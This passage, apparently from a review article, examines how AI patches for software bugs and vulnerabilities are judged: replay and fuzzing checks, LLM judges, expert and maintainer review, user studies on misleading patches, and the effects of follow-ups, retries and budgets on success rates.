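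The output check matters most for mistakes that no longer cause a crash. Without it, the average success rate would rise by 8.1 points, and every agent would gain between 4.7 and 11.3. Codex would gain 18 tasks and reach 67.6%. Shen and colleagues read all 18 patches and concluded that none fixed the vulnerability. This is good evidence that the comparison with the reference patch isn't too strict, although it covers only one agent.

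Some wrong patches still pass every check. A manual review of the passing patches found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, another system from the AI Cyber Challenge, left part of the root cause in place. These patches changed the program's state in ways that none of the generated inputs exercised. If Shen and colleagues counted them as failures, Codex's success rate would fall from 59.2% to about 55%, and Atlantis's from 48.4% to about 45%.

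The method also requires a reference patch, which doesn't exist for a new bug. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, although this would penalize a repair that changes behaviour on purpose. Sijwali and colleagues use a less demanding substitute in RootSink, where the scorer can reject a patch if harmless inputs reach less than 90% of the code features they reached before the patch.

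### Comparing a patch with the developers' own

Live-kBench has no reference behaviour to compare with, so Huang and colleagues report two rates, one for patches that stop the crash and one for those that also match the developers' fix. Among the models they compared, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both, with one attempt per bug. It stopped 396 of the 534 kernel crashes (74%), but only 106 of its patches (20%) also matched the developers' fix. The quality of the other 290 patches that stopped the crash is unknown.

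Each patched kernel has to survive 25 replays of the crashing program, because many kernel crashes depend on timing. If an unrepaired bug crashes the kernel in one run out of ten, a useless patch has a 59% chance of surviving five replays (0.9⁵) but only a 7% chance of surviving 25 (0.9²⁵). Of 5,340 patches from Gemini 3 Pro, 285 survived the first five replays but crashed in a later one, which lowered the success rate by about 5 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that another 25 replays would lower it by 2 to 3 points at most.

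An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares each patch with the developers' patch. It receives both patches and the developers' description of the change, then votes nine times on whether the patches are equivalent, and the majority decides. The patches must match in structure and logic, with only differences such as variable names allowed.

Huang and colleagues tested the judge on 79 patches that other researchers had already compared by hand. It agreed with the human comparisons on 71 (90%), and kappa is about 0.76. A judge that always answered "different" would have agreed on 54 (68%). The judge's agreement is much better than that of the judges assessing the causal chain in Porbeck and colleagues' study, probably because this question is narrower. The result may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, since Huang and colleagues tried four models on the same 79 patches and kept the best, but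 the other three also agreed on at least 68.

The judge found 23 equivalent patches where people had found 25, so its mistakes hardly affect the total. The match rate is low mainly because the rule excludes every correct patch that works differently from the developers' patch. The programmers in DBGBench found correct alternatives for most of the bugs. The judge might even reject the one-line repair of the pjsip check, although that repair corrects the same mistake as the developers' patch.

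Huang and colleagues therefore put the true share of valid patches between the two rates, 20% and 74%. Both limits are approximate. A correct patch can fail the replay test if the crashing program goes on to trigger a separate, older bug, which the researchers found had happened in some of the crashes that Gemini 3 Pro never resolved. A match with the developers' patch is weak evidence if that patch was itself wrong, as with the deleted macro in Skia.

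The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Huang and colleagues told an agent which files the developers had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69% instead of 75%) but matched the developers slightly more often (17% instead of 15%). They attribute this to the agent suppressing fewer crashes once it was working in the right files. Judged by the crash rate alone, the agent would seem to have done worse with the extra information.

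### Reading the patches that pass

Alternatively, people can read the patches that pass the automatic checks. In *SoK*, a study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed patches from Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent that searches code and writes patches. In *CONTRAFIX*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed patches from their agent of the same name and an earlier one, AgenticRepair. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* compares Codex with Kumushi, an agent its researchers built. The last two rows of the table are from PatchBench.

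| Agent | Checks the patches had passed | Patches reviewed | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRepair, GPT-5.2 | SEC-bench's own check | 150 | 69% |
| ContraFix, GPT-5 mini | SEC-bench's own check | 184 | 42% |
| MultiRetrieval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Replay and functional tests | 57 | 46% |
| Claude Code | Replay and functional tests | 53 | 38% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Replay, project tests, 12 hours of fuzzing | 153 | 22% |
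| Kumushi, GPT-5.2 | Replay, project tests, 12 hours of fuzzing | 152 | 15% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | PatchBench's full checks | 126 | 7% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | PatchBench's full checks | 103 | 7% |

Reviewers rejected fewer patches where the automatic checks were stricter. But the bugs, models and review standards also differ from row to row, so the table cannot show how much each check contributes. People do not necessarily do better than the agents, since reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches in DBGBench that passed the previously failing test.

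Shen and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that 16% to 38% of the patches that pass every automatic check are still wrong. This range combines two measurements. The 38% comes from a laboratory test in which two security experts rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed the automatic checks. The 16% comes from the competition, where 6 of the 37 patches that counted for Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, were wrong. Atlantis had tested those patches before submission, but with its own checks, which included an LLM judge.

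The range also doesn't describe the competition as a whole. Among the seven finalists, the share of wrong patches ran from zero, for a team with 11 patches, to 77%, for a team with 60. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worst results mostly to bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks. Teams lost points for wrong submissions and could decline to submit, so a low error rate might reflect caution as well as skill.

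The laboratory test covered all 63 vulnerabilities from the final, 40 in C and 23 in Java. MultiRetrieval produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 57 of them, and Claude Code did so for 53. After the expert review, Claude Code was ahead, 33 to 31. The review took one person-week for each tool.

Many of the rejected patches treated the symptom, for example by limiting a loop's iterations instead of correcting the condition that made it endless. Others changed results that no test checked. One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the conversion there depends on neighbouring pixels. A patch for the proxy program shadowsocks added a `break` that made part of the encoding code unreachable. In the network analyser Wireshark, patches relied on a packet's declared length instead of the length the program had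 verified, a mistake similar to the one in pjsip.

Liu and colleagues found that the two agents in their study tended to fail differently. Of AgenticRepair's 150 patches, 81 rejected or changed valid behaviour and 22 were incomplete. Of ContraFix's 184 patches, 44 were incomplete and 33 rejected or changed valid behaviour. One of those 33 was for OpenJPEG, an image library. The file format's header contains a width, a height and a maximum pixel value, which may be on one line or spread over several. ContraFix's patch rejected any file that didn't have all three on the same line, which blocked the malicious file and many valid ones.

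Two software engineering researchers with doctoral training labelled these patches without knowing which agent had written them. They agreed on 84.8% of the patches before discussing the rest, with a kappa of 0.78. On the full set of 200 bugs, the review reduced ContraFix's success rate from 92% to 53.5% and AgenticRepair's from 75% to 23.5%.

Automatic checks could not separate two agents, Codex and Kumushi, that both ran on GPT-5.2 and tried to repair the same 178 C and C++ bugs. The researchers replayed the crashing input, ran the project's tests, and then fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours, starting from the crashing input. Codex's patches passed all three checks on 86.0% of the bugs and Kumushi's on 85.4%.

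Graduate students with experience in vulnerability research then judged whether each patch repaired the root cause or only a symptom. Three of them labelled every patch, with the agents' names hidden, and the majority decided. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's passing patches and 77.8% of Codex's repaired the root cause. That difference could be due to chance, but a direct comparison favoured Kumushi more clearly. For the 144 bugs that both agents had apparently fixed, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with no preference in 37 cases. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

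One of Codex's weaker patches was for the audio library libsndfile. While working on the bug, Codex correctly stated that the program should reject files whose block size doesn't fit the number of channels. After reading more code, it dropped most of that check and added guards where the overflow occurred. A grader who read only its reasoning would have given it credit for a diagnosis that its patch didn't use.

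Codex did better on another mruby bug that also began in the compiler and crashed in the virtual machine. Kumushi, which starts its search from the crash, added a guard in the virtual machine. Codex wrote a tool to display the bytecode, found that a jump landed in the middle of an instruction, and corrected the compiler.

The reviewers didn't always agree about what counts as a root-cause fix. Pairs of reviewers gave the same label to 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.62. They had no separate label for a patch that repairs the cause but breaks valid behaviour, which may partly explain why they rejected fewer patches than Liu and colleagues' reviewers did. The researchers estimate that reviewing a patch takes 16 minutes, so three people would need about 244 hours in total to review all 305.

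## What makes a fix actionable

An assistant's success rate depends on how much of the repair it has to finish, because reviewers can reject a patch that passes every test and programmers can use advice that contains no code. For ChatDBG's Python programs, Levin and colleagues required an accurate explanation of the error and an actionable fix, which could be either code or prose that made every necessary detail explicit. They applied the same rule to fixes for the C and C++ programs but reported explanations separately.

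Under this definition, a fix must be specific enough that the programmer knows what to change and where, it must be correct, and the programmer must be able to apply it and check the result. In the Python experiment, some failed answers came close to the cause but didn't propose a specific change, and others proposed a specific change that would have introduced a new bug. The experiment doesn't show whether users could apply and check the fixes, because the researchers read the answers themselves.

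### One crash, seven possible answers

One of the eight C and C++ bugs in ChatDBG's evaluation is in cpp-peglib, a C++ library for building parsers. The programmer writes a grammar, a set of rules for a language, and the library uses it to turn text into a tree of nodes. NVD's *CVE-2020-23914 Detail* describes what is probably the same bug, although Levin and colleagues give no CVE number. The function `optimize()`, which works on the tree, follows a null pointer, which an attacker can use to crash the program.

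Suppose a program parses an invalid file, which leaves a node missing from the tree, and then calls `optimize()`. An assistant could respond in any of these ways, which are invented for illustration and ordered roughly from least to most complete.

| Type of answer | What the assistant might return | What the programmer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct account of the crash | "`optimize()` follows a null pointer because a node is missing." | Find out why, then design, write and test a fix |
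| Suggested next steps | "Print the parent node. Check whether parsing succeeded before `optimize()` ran." | Run the commands and interpret the results |
| Fix in prose | "If parsing fails, report the error and stop before calling `optimize()`." | Write and test the code |
| Code for the proximate cause | A null check at the top of `optimize()` | Find out why the node is missing |
| Code for the root cause | A check on the result of parsing | Apply the change and test it |
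| Patch that builds and passes tests | The change in the source files, with the invalid file and the project's tests rerun | Review it for anything the tests miss |
| Patch a maintainer would merge | The tested change in the project's own style, with a new test for the invalid file | Approve it |

In simplified C++, the two code fixes might look like this:

```
proximate cause, inside optimize():

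    if (!node) return nullptr;

root cause, in the program that calls it:

    if (!parser.parse(text, tree)) {
        std::cerr << "syntax error\n";
        return 1;
    }
    tree = optimize(tree);
```

With the null check, the program continues with an incomplete tree without reporting that the file was invalid, while the check on parsing gives the user an error message. The library's grammar checker already produces messages of this kind. An example in *peglint*, DragonFly BSD's copy of the checker's manual, shows the file, line and column where a grammar refers to a rule that doesn't exist.

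The order in the table is not strict, because an answer can be complete in form and still miss the root cause. The prose fix above addresses the root cause, so it's worth more than working code for the null check. The null check could also build and pass every test if no test covers invalid files. ChatDBG's graders gave credit for a prose fix or anything ranked higher.

A fix can also earn full credit from a grader and still be unfit to merge. The accepted root-cause fix for this bug was to warn or exit. But cpp-peglib is a header-only library, which other programs compile into their own code. If it called `exit`, one invalid file could shut down a web server that used it. A maintainer would probably want the library to return an error and let the calling program decide what to do.

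### Credit for stopping the crash

There is a reasonable case for counting the null check as a success. If a program crashes on the third of 500 files, the check lets it process the remaining 497, and the programmer may find further bugs. It also protects a running service from an attacker while someone looks for the cause. Levin and colleagues give the null check partial credit for the first reason.

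However, the check can hide a failure. A missing node then causes trouble later, in code that expects a complete tree, and the programmer no longer has a crash to start from. Truncating a long file name in GZIP has the same effect. Levin and colleagues call the truncating fixes correct but say a robust fix would also need validation.

The value of a temporary fix depends largely on whether the programmer knows it is temporary. An assistant could offer the null check, explain that the node is missing because parsing failed, and recommend reporting that error. The programmer could then continue debugging without mistaking the check for a repair. The prompt that Levin and colleagues print for a Python session asks for either a fix for the root cause or suggestions for further debugging, so it leaves no obvious place for such an answer.

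Under those instructions, a model that has found only the null pointer should suggest next steps. Those suggestions get no credit as a fix, although a null check gets proximate-cause credit. Suggestions can still lead to a correct diagnosis. In one of the paper's Python examples, ChatDBG couldn't explain why an average was wrong and suggested checking the expected value. After the user confirmed that the value was right, ChatDBG correctly identified the small number of random trials as the cause.

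### What programmers do with a wrong suggestion

ChatDBG only proposes changes, so Levin and colleagues rely on the user to catch wrong fixes. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) tested how well programmers do that. They gave 40 computer science students, with a median of six years' programming experience, four debugging tasks each. The tasks came from nine real bugs in open-source Java projects, and participants had about 30 minutes per task.

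In one task, a participant had only the project's tests. In the others, the participant also received a suggested patch: the developers' own fix, a correct patch from an automatic repair tool, or a deceptive patch that passed all the project's tests but didn't properly repair the bug. The researchers warned participants that passing the tests didn't prove a fix was right, but didn't tell them which kind of patch they had.

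| Suggestion | Correct patch | Plausible but wrong | Failed a test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The rows add up to 169 instead of 160 because the tool's patch and the developers' fix were identical for one bug, so nine sessions count in both of the last two rows.

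Eladawy and colleagues report that a correct tool suggestion increased debugging success by 14,000%, a figure that comes from a statistical model of the odds of success. The share of participants who submitted a correct patch rose from 38% to 98%. With a deceptive suggestion, that share fell to 20%, although the evidence for this drop is weaker (p = 0.08). The evidence is much clearer that deceptive suggestions increased plausible but wrong patches, from 15% to 68%.

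Participants rated deceptive suggestions 6.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.8 for the tools' correct ones, but many submitted them anyway. After 30 of the 40 tasks with a deceptive suggestion, the participant's written explanation showed no understanding of the bug, and in 23 of those 30 the participant still used the suggestion as the patch. The researchers found no sign that more experienced programmers were better at spotting bad suggestions.

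Whether suggestions help overall therefore depends on how many of them are correct. If *c* is the share of correct suggestions, the table gives two break-even points against working without suggestions:

```
correct patches:            0.978 × c + 0.200 × (1 − c) = 0.375    c ≈ 0.22
plausible but wrong ones:   0.000 × c + 0.675 × (1 − c) = 0.150    c ≈ 0.78
```

Programmers submit more correct patches with a tool than without one if the tool is right more than 22% of the time. They also submit more wrong patches that pass the tests, unless the tool is right at least 78% of the time. About 40% of ChatDBG's C and C++ fixes addressed the root cause. If programmers handled its other fixes as these students handled deceptive suggestions, 51% would submit a correct patch, compared with 38% without a tool, and 41% would submit a wrong patch that passes the tests, compared with 15%.

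This experiment is only a rough guide because the students worked on unfamiliar Java code and the researchers chose bugs that needed a change in one place. The suggestions also came from older repair tools, without explanations. ChatDBG's explanations might help a user see that a fix is shallow, or might make it more convincing. Levin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the benefits of good advice outweigh the risks of bad advice. Eladawy and colleagues more cautiously say that the balance depends on the tool's ratio of correct to deceptive suggestions and on how much harm a wrong patch does.

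Other experiments found similar results. In *Program Repair* (2022), people with repair tools fixed more bugs correctly, but incorrect patches still easily misled them, even though they spent extra time trying to identify those patches. Eladawy and colleagues also describe a study in which programmers received five patches for a bug, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. They were no faster and no more often right than programmers who had only the bug's location. Counting an assistant as successful if one of its many attempts is correct assumes that the user can find that attempt, and this result suggests that many users can't.

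### Advice that the user has to act on

In a live debugging session, an assistant can ask the user for missing information before it proposes anything. Bajpai, Chopra and colleagues tested this in *Let's Fix this Together* with Robin, a debugging assistant for Microsoft's Visual Studio. Sixteen Microsoft developers each worked on two C# bugs, one with Robin and the other with the existing GitHub Copilot Chat. Both assistants ran on GPT-4 and could see the error, the call stack and the local variables.

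In the easier task, the `ToJson` method wrote an object to a stream and then read the stream without returning to the start, so it produced an empty string. Another method later failed on that string, after `ToJson` had left the call stack. In the paper's sample session, Copilot Chat first suggested throwing a clearer error when the string was empty, then catching the error inside the test. Both suggestions included code a developer could paste in, but neither addressed the cause.

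Robin asked the developer to check the string's value, asked for the code of `ToJson`, and then proposed the missing line, `stream.Position = 0`. Its first two replies only suggested next steps, which rank near the bottom of the scale, but they led to the right fix.

Across both tasks, developers found the faulty method in 15 of 16 attempts with Robin and 6 of 16 with Copilot Chat. They fixed the bug in 14 attempts with Robin and 4 with Copilot Chat. A fix counted only if it did essentially the same thing as the project's own. Copilot Chat's early fixes often distracted beginner and intermediate developers from their own plans, and five participants accepted one that didn't address the cause.

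*Exploring Interaction Patterns for Debugging* (Chopra, Soares and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on Robin, reported a fivefold improvement in fixes with 12 developers. With 16 developers, the improvement was 3.5-fold. These ratios are unstable because the denominator is a handful of successes with the older assistant. Robin also differed from Copilot Chat in several ways, including its suggested replies, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking questions. Robin's creators ran the study.

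Participants also wanted different things from the assistant. Beginners valued detailed instructions on where to set a breakpoint and which variable to watch. One developer with 21 years of experience asked why Robin didn't carry out the steps itself. The same reply can be actionable for one user and tedious for another, so a grader reading transcripts can't easily score it.

Partial advice can be enough for users who know how to act on it. In the small user study in *MintHint* (2013), programmers who received repair hints completed all ten tasks, while those without hints left some unfinished. The evidence from Robin and the Java experiments doesn't cover C or C++, where a wrong fix may corrupt memory instead of producing an error message.

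### Whether experts agree that a fix is good enough

Google engineers studied the same question, mostly on C++ bugs, in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They began with 52 patches for five bugs that Google's sanitizers had found. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug. Three of the researchers each read the bug reports and the developers' fixes, wrote their own requirements for a valid patch, and judged every patch against them.

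Researchers who judged the same patches agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about the root cause, whether to allow unnecessary changes, and requirements such as coding practice. Each researcher then judged the patches again using a colleague's requirements, and agreed only moderately with their own earlier verdicts (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49). Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in their requirements and not from how well each person read the code. When three new raters used one agreed list of requirements per bug, kappa rose to 0.66.

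A shared list of requirements makes graders consistent, but someone still has to choose the requirements. In one of the paper's examples, a C++ class has an uninitialized variable, and the list requires the programmer to give it a particular initial value where the class declares it. A patch that set the same value in the constructor would normally stop the error but would fail this list. ChatDBG's criteria can also exclude workable fixes.

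The main evaluation covered 115 patches for 48 bugs, of which 44 were in C++, three in Go and one in Java. Data races were the largest group, with 17 bugs, so the set includes many of the timing-dependent bugs that most public collections leave out. Three researchers judged each patch against the agreed requirements. They were unanimous on 81 patches (70%) and settled the rest by discussion. They accepted 44 of the 115 (38%), although every patch had passed the original test.

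Shi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge patches with the same lists. It accepted 93% of the patches that people had judged valid, but 35% of the patches it accepted were invalid. It agreed with people less when it was given the developers' fix instead of a list (a kappa of 0.39 versus 0.57), probably because a single reference patch doesn't show which of its details are essential.

The judge's reasons for rejecting patches suggest what makes a working fix acceptable. It rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the test. In 61% of those rejections, the patch broke a specific requirement on the list, such as one on coding style, memory management or the scope of the change. Only 27% failed to address the root cause. These percentages are approximate because the judge made mistakes and the researchers used the same model to categorize its reasons.

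### Whether a maintainer would merge it

Google's raters were experienced engineers but had not written the code they were judging. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for bugs and requests from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

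The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline and divided each model's approval rate by it, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below their adjusted test scores.

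Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke something else or didn't resolve the issue. The review was lenient in that METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, but it was also harder because they couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks on the old versions of the code.

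The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rates are out of date. They also don't transfer directly to C and C++, where a maintainer has to consider memory ownership and behaviour on different compilers as well as style. Google's study covers C++ but measures validity rather than merging, so neither study gives a merge rate for a C or C++ project.

A rejected patch can also become usable after revision. Eladawy and colleagues mention that Facebook's developers judged 48% of the patches from SapFix, the company's automatic repair tool, to be correct, and edited half of those before using them. Counting only the patches used unchanged would have given a success rate of about 24%. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer asked for changes.

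## How the number of queries and the budget change the success rate

An assistant succeeds more often when it gets another try, but how much more depends on what it learns between tries and on who decides that it needs another. ChatDBG's widely quoted success rates on Python come from an experiment in which Levin and colleagues gave it more help step by step.

### ChatDBG on 22 student programs

The programs came from two introductory university courses. Eight were scripts that read files and processed text, and fourteen were Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with its output, in which students analyzed tables of data. The longest had 181 lines. Ten crashed. The other twelve ran but computed something wrong, such as a confidence interval with the wrong percentile. For these, the researchers replaced the failed course tests with assertions so that the debugger would stop where an assertion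 failed. The programs were unpublished, so the model could not have memorized their fixes.

Levin and colleagues ran each program ten times under each of five configurations, 1,100 runs in all:

| Configuration | Stack trace sent to the model | Debugger commands | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default stack | Ordinary, with 5 lines of code per call | No | "why?" |
| Enriched stack | With variable values and 10 lines per call | No | "why?" |
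| Take the wheel | Enriched | Yes | "why?" |
| Targeted question | Enriched | Yes | A question about this failure |
| Dialog | Enriched | Yes | The same question, then a follow-up |

The targeted questions included a little information about what should have happened, without hinting at the cause. For a notebook with code that tried to sample more rows than its data contained, the question was "Why am I not able to sample 100 rows?" If a program had computed a wrong value, the question described the correct one.

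When asked "why?" and given debugger access, ChatDBG gave an accurate explanation and an actionable fix in 57% of runs, nearly twice its rate with the enriched stack alone. A targeted question raised the rate to 67%, and a follow-up raised it to 85%. The ChatDBG paper's introduction gives 87% for one or two queries, but its abstract and results section give 85%.

The follow-up was the same for every program. It asked the model to continue explaining and to "give me a fix to make it work as I describe", without giving any feedback on the first answer. Levin and colleagues note that follow-ups written for the particular program work better, so 85% may underestimate what an attentive user could achieve.

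They suggest the follow-up helped because a limit on reply length kept the model from reasoning far enough in one step. The follow-up's wording may also have helped, because it explicitly demands a fix, while ChatDBG's standing instructions also allow suggestions for further debugging, which earn no credit. A longer first reply, or a first question that explicitly demanded a fix, might have produced part of the gain without a second query.

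The 67% and the 85% probably come from separate runs, since Levin and colleagues describe ten runs per program for each configuration and observe that adding features sometimes lowered a program's success rate. They don't say explicitly that the dialogs started afresh, or how they graded a dialog whose first answer was right and second answer wrong. The 18-point gain is therefore best read as a net difference between two groups of 220 runs, not as a count of dialogs in which the follow-up corrected a wrong first answer.

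### How much work fits into one query

A query in this experiment is one message from the user. The model could call the debugger repeatedly before replying. Its prompt included the instruction to do so "as many times as you would like", and it issued between 0 and 12 debugger commands per run. An average targeted question used about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), cost $0.12 and took 25 seconds.

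Robin, the Visual Studio assistant that asks the developer for missing values, might need several queries to collect what ChatDBG's model looks up in a single query. A comparison by number of queries would favour ChatDBG even if both models did the same amount of reasoning. The gap can be much larger with agents, as in Live-kBench, where one attempt at a kernel crash averaged 34 calls to the language model.

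The choice of commands also matters. In notebooks, the most valuable one was `slice`, which collects the earlier code that affected a variable. Without it, giving the model access to the debugger rarely improved the results, so one query with a good command can help more than several without one.

A follow-up cost about as much as the first question, so a dialog cost about $0.24. If the user sent a follow-up only after a failed first answer, the average session would cost $0.12 × 1.33, or $0.16. The cost per success would then be about $0.19, compared with $0.18 for single queries and $0.28 if the user always asked twice. Follow-ups would therefore add successes at little extra cost, but only if the user could tell which answers had failed.

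### Follow-ups, fresh attempts and retries

With one targeted question, 33 of every 100 trials failed, and after the follow-up, 15 did. Assuming the follow-up made no correct answers wrong, it turned about 18 of the 33 failures (55%) into successes.

A user could instead have closed the session and asked the same question again. If ChatDBG had a 67% chance on every program, and the two tries were independent, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. That is better than the dialog. But some programs are harder than others, and a second try helps least on the programs that need it most:

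```
every program at 67%:                   1 − 0.33²               = 0.89
half the programs at 95%, half at 39%:  1 − (0.05² + 0.61²) / 2 = 0.81
two thirds at 100%, one third at 0%:                              0.67
```

The average success rate for a single try is 67% in all three cases. Two independent tries succeed at the rate they would if all programs had the same success rate, minus the variance of the success rates across programs. A follow-up and a fresh try break even at a variance of about 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the success rates varied more than that, the follow-up beat a fresh try.

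Levin and colleagues could settle this without new runs, because they already have ten for each program. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, give the standard estimate, known as pass@k, for the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, then:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If six of ten runs on a program succeeded, 6 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%. Averaging pass@2 over the 22 programs would give a success rate for two fresh tries that could be fairly compared with the 85%.

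Researchers also measure a third kind of repetition, in which software tests each patch and returns the result to the model. All three can appear in a paper as "two attempts", but they differ in what the model knows and in what triggers another try:

| Kind of repetition | What the model knows on the next try | What triggers the next try |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up query | Its earlier answer and anything the user adds | The user |
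| Fresh attempt | Only the original failure | A number fixed in advance |
| Retry after a test | Its earlier patch and the test result | A failed test |

A fresh attempt can avoid an earlier wrong idea because the model no longer sees it. A follow-up can add information that only the user has, such as what the program is for. Retrying helps if the test result is informative, but it stops as soon as the test passes, even if the patch is wrong.

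### Repair loops on small programs

Most studies that compare these kinds of repetition use short programs because they make it practical to run thousands of attempts. None of the four studies in this part uses bugs from real C or C++ projects.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared retries with fresh attempts on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems in which the model writes a function from a description. Each model had up to five tries:

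| Model | Retries with error messages | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Every model except the weakest did at least as well with retries as with fresh attempts. Retries also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, partly because they stop after a success. The number of problems solved differed by only a few per model, and the fresh attempts used a more random setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error message.

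The type of error mattered more. The models eventually repaired about 77% of the failures in which the code used an undefined name, where the error message includes the missing name, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. A sanitizer report falls between these two cases because it identifies the bad access precisely but not its cause.

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed up to ten repairs in several existing tools that generate code, write tests or translate programs between languages. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, and there was almost none after five to seven. This held for all three language models tested, although they didn't repeat every run.

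They also tested two versions of one tool. One had the tests in its first prompt, and the other saw test results only after its first answer failed. The first repair raised the share of completed tasks by 5% in the version with the tests and almost tenfold in the version without them. Both success rates then leveled off in much the same way. The model received roughly the same information in both versions, either before or after its first answer, so a study can create a large "gain from feedback" by holding information back at the start.

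The success curve can flatten even if a model isn't getting worse at debugging, because fewer bugs remain after each try. At a constant 67% chance per try, a model would fix 67 of 100 bugs on the first try, 22 on the second, 7 on the third and 2 on the fourth. If the bugs also differ in difficulty, the hard ones are left for later tries, and the curve flattens sooner.

Adnan and Kuhn argue that models do lose effectiveness as a conversation goes on, and they fit a decay curve to results from 18 models on HumanEval:

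```
E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)        half-life = ln 2 / λ
```

E(t) is the effectiveness of try number t, E₀ is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, and λ (lambda) is how fast effectiveness declines. For gpt-4-1106-preview, the model that ChatDBG used, λ is 0.76, so each debugging try is about half as effective as the one before. That model solved 90% of the problems on the first attempt and 97% after five more tries. However, the curve fits the model's results poorly, so the halving is only a rough estimate.

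The restart experiment is better evidence that the conversation itself becomes an obstacle. Nine models had the same six tries, but partway through, the conversation was cleared and the original problem was presented again. When the restart came where the curve predicted an 80% loss of effectiveness, all nine models scored higher, though some solved only about one more problem. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73% to 82%. With an earlier restart, at a predicted 50% loss, seven models improved and two got slightly worse. Evidently, a model can waste tries repairing its own wrong idea when it would do better to start again.

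The closest of these studies to C debugging is Farzandway and Ghassemi (2025), in *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models*. They used 3,902 faulty C programs that contestants had submitted to programming competitions. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the success rates were:

| What the model received | One query | Repeated queries with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 29.0% | not tested |
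| The program and its test results | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| The same, with suspicious lines marked | 41.1% | 44.9% |

The marks came from a statistical method that compares the lines run by failing tests with those run by passing ones. Adding the test results and the marks raised the single-query success rate by 12 points, and repetition then added only 4. A repeated session took about 80 seconds instead of 17, partly because the servers were overloaded. The rate stopped improving after four rounds, even when the researchers allowed nine. As in ChatDBG's Python experiment, including more information in the first query helped considerably, and it took almost no extra time.

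### Five dollars or twenty-five

Agents on real C and C++ bugs work with far larger budgets, so they could in principle keep improving for longer. Shen and colleagues limited most of the agents on PatchBench to $5 per task, about 80 times what ChatDBG spent per run on C and C++. To test whether that budget limited the agents' success, they let the best agent from each of three model families spend up to $25 per task and saved its patch at every $5 mark.

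| Agent | Solved at $5 | Best rate up to $25 | Reached the $5 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% | 8.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% | 5.6% |

Codex reached a 61.5% success rate with a $15 budget, an increase of five tasks out of 213, and did no better with $25. At $25, no agent hit the limit on more than three tasks (1.4%).

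Because Shen and colleagues took all the snapshots from the same run, chance differences between runs can't explain the change from one mark to the next. The increase had to be small because a higher limit can help only if the lower one stopped the agent, and in more than nine tasks out of ten the agent had already stopped by itself. Codex used up its budget in 14 tasks, so even solving all of them with an unlimited budget would have raised its success rate by only 6.6 points.

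The experiment therefore measures how much a larger budget helps agents that decide for themselves when they have finished. It doesn't show what would happen if someone made them continue, for instance by running several fresh attempts or giving them stricter tests. The 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved may be beyond current models, or every agent may have stopped too soon.

Huang and colleagues found a similarly small effect in Live-kBench. They first ran the agent with no limit, found that the average cost was below $5.55 for 95% of the bugs, and set a limit of $5.60. With Gemini 3 Pro, the limit lowered the share of crashes stopped from 75.0% to 70.2%, and the share of patches that matched the developers' fix from 15.3% to 14.7%. They based the limit on the agent's actual spending, whereas many studies choose a round number.

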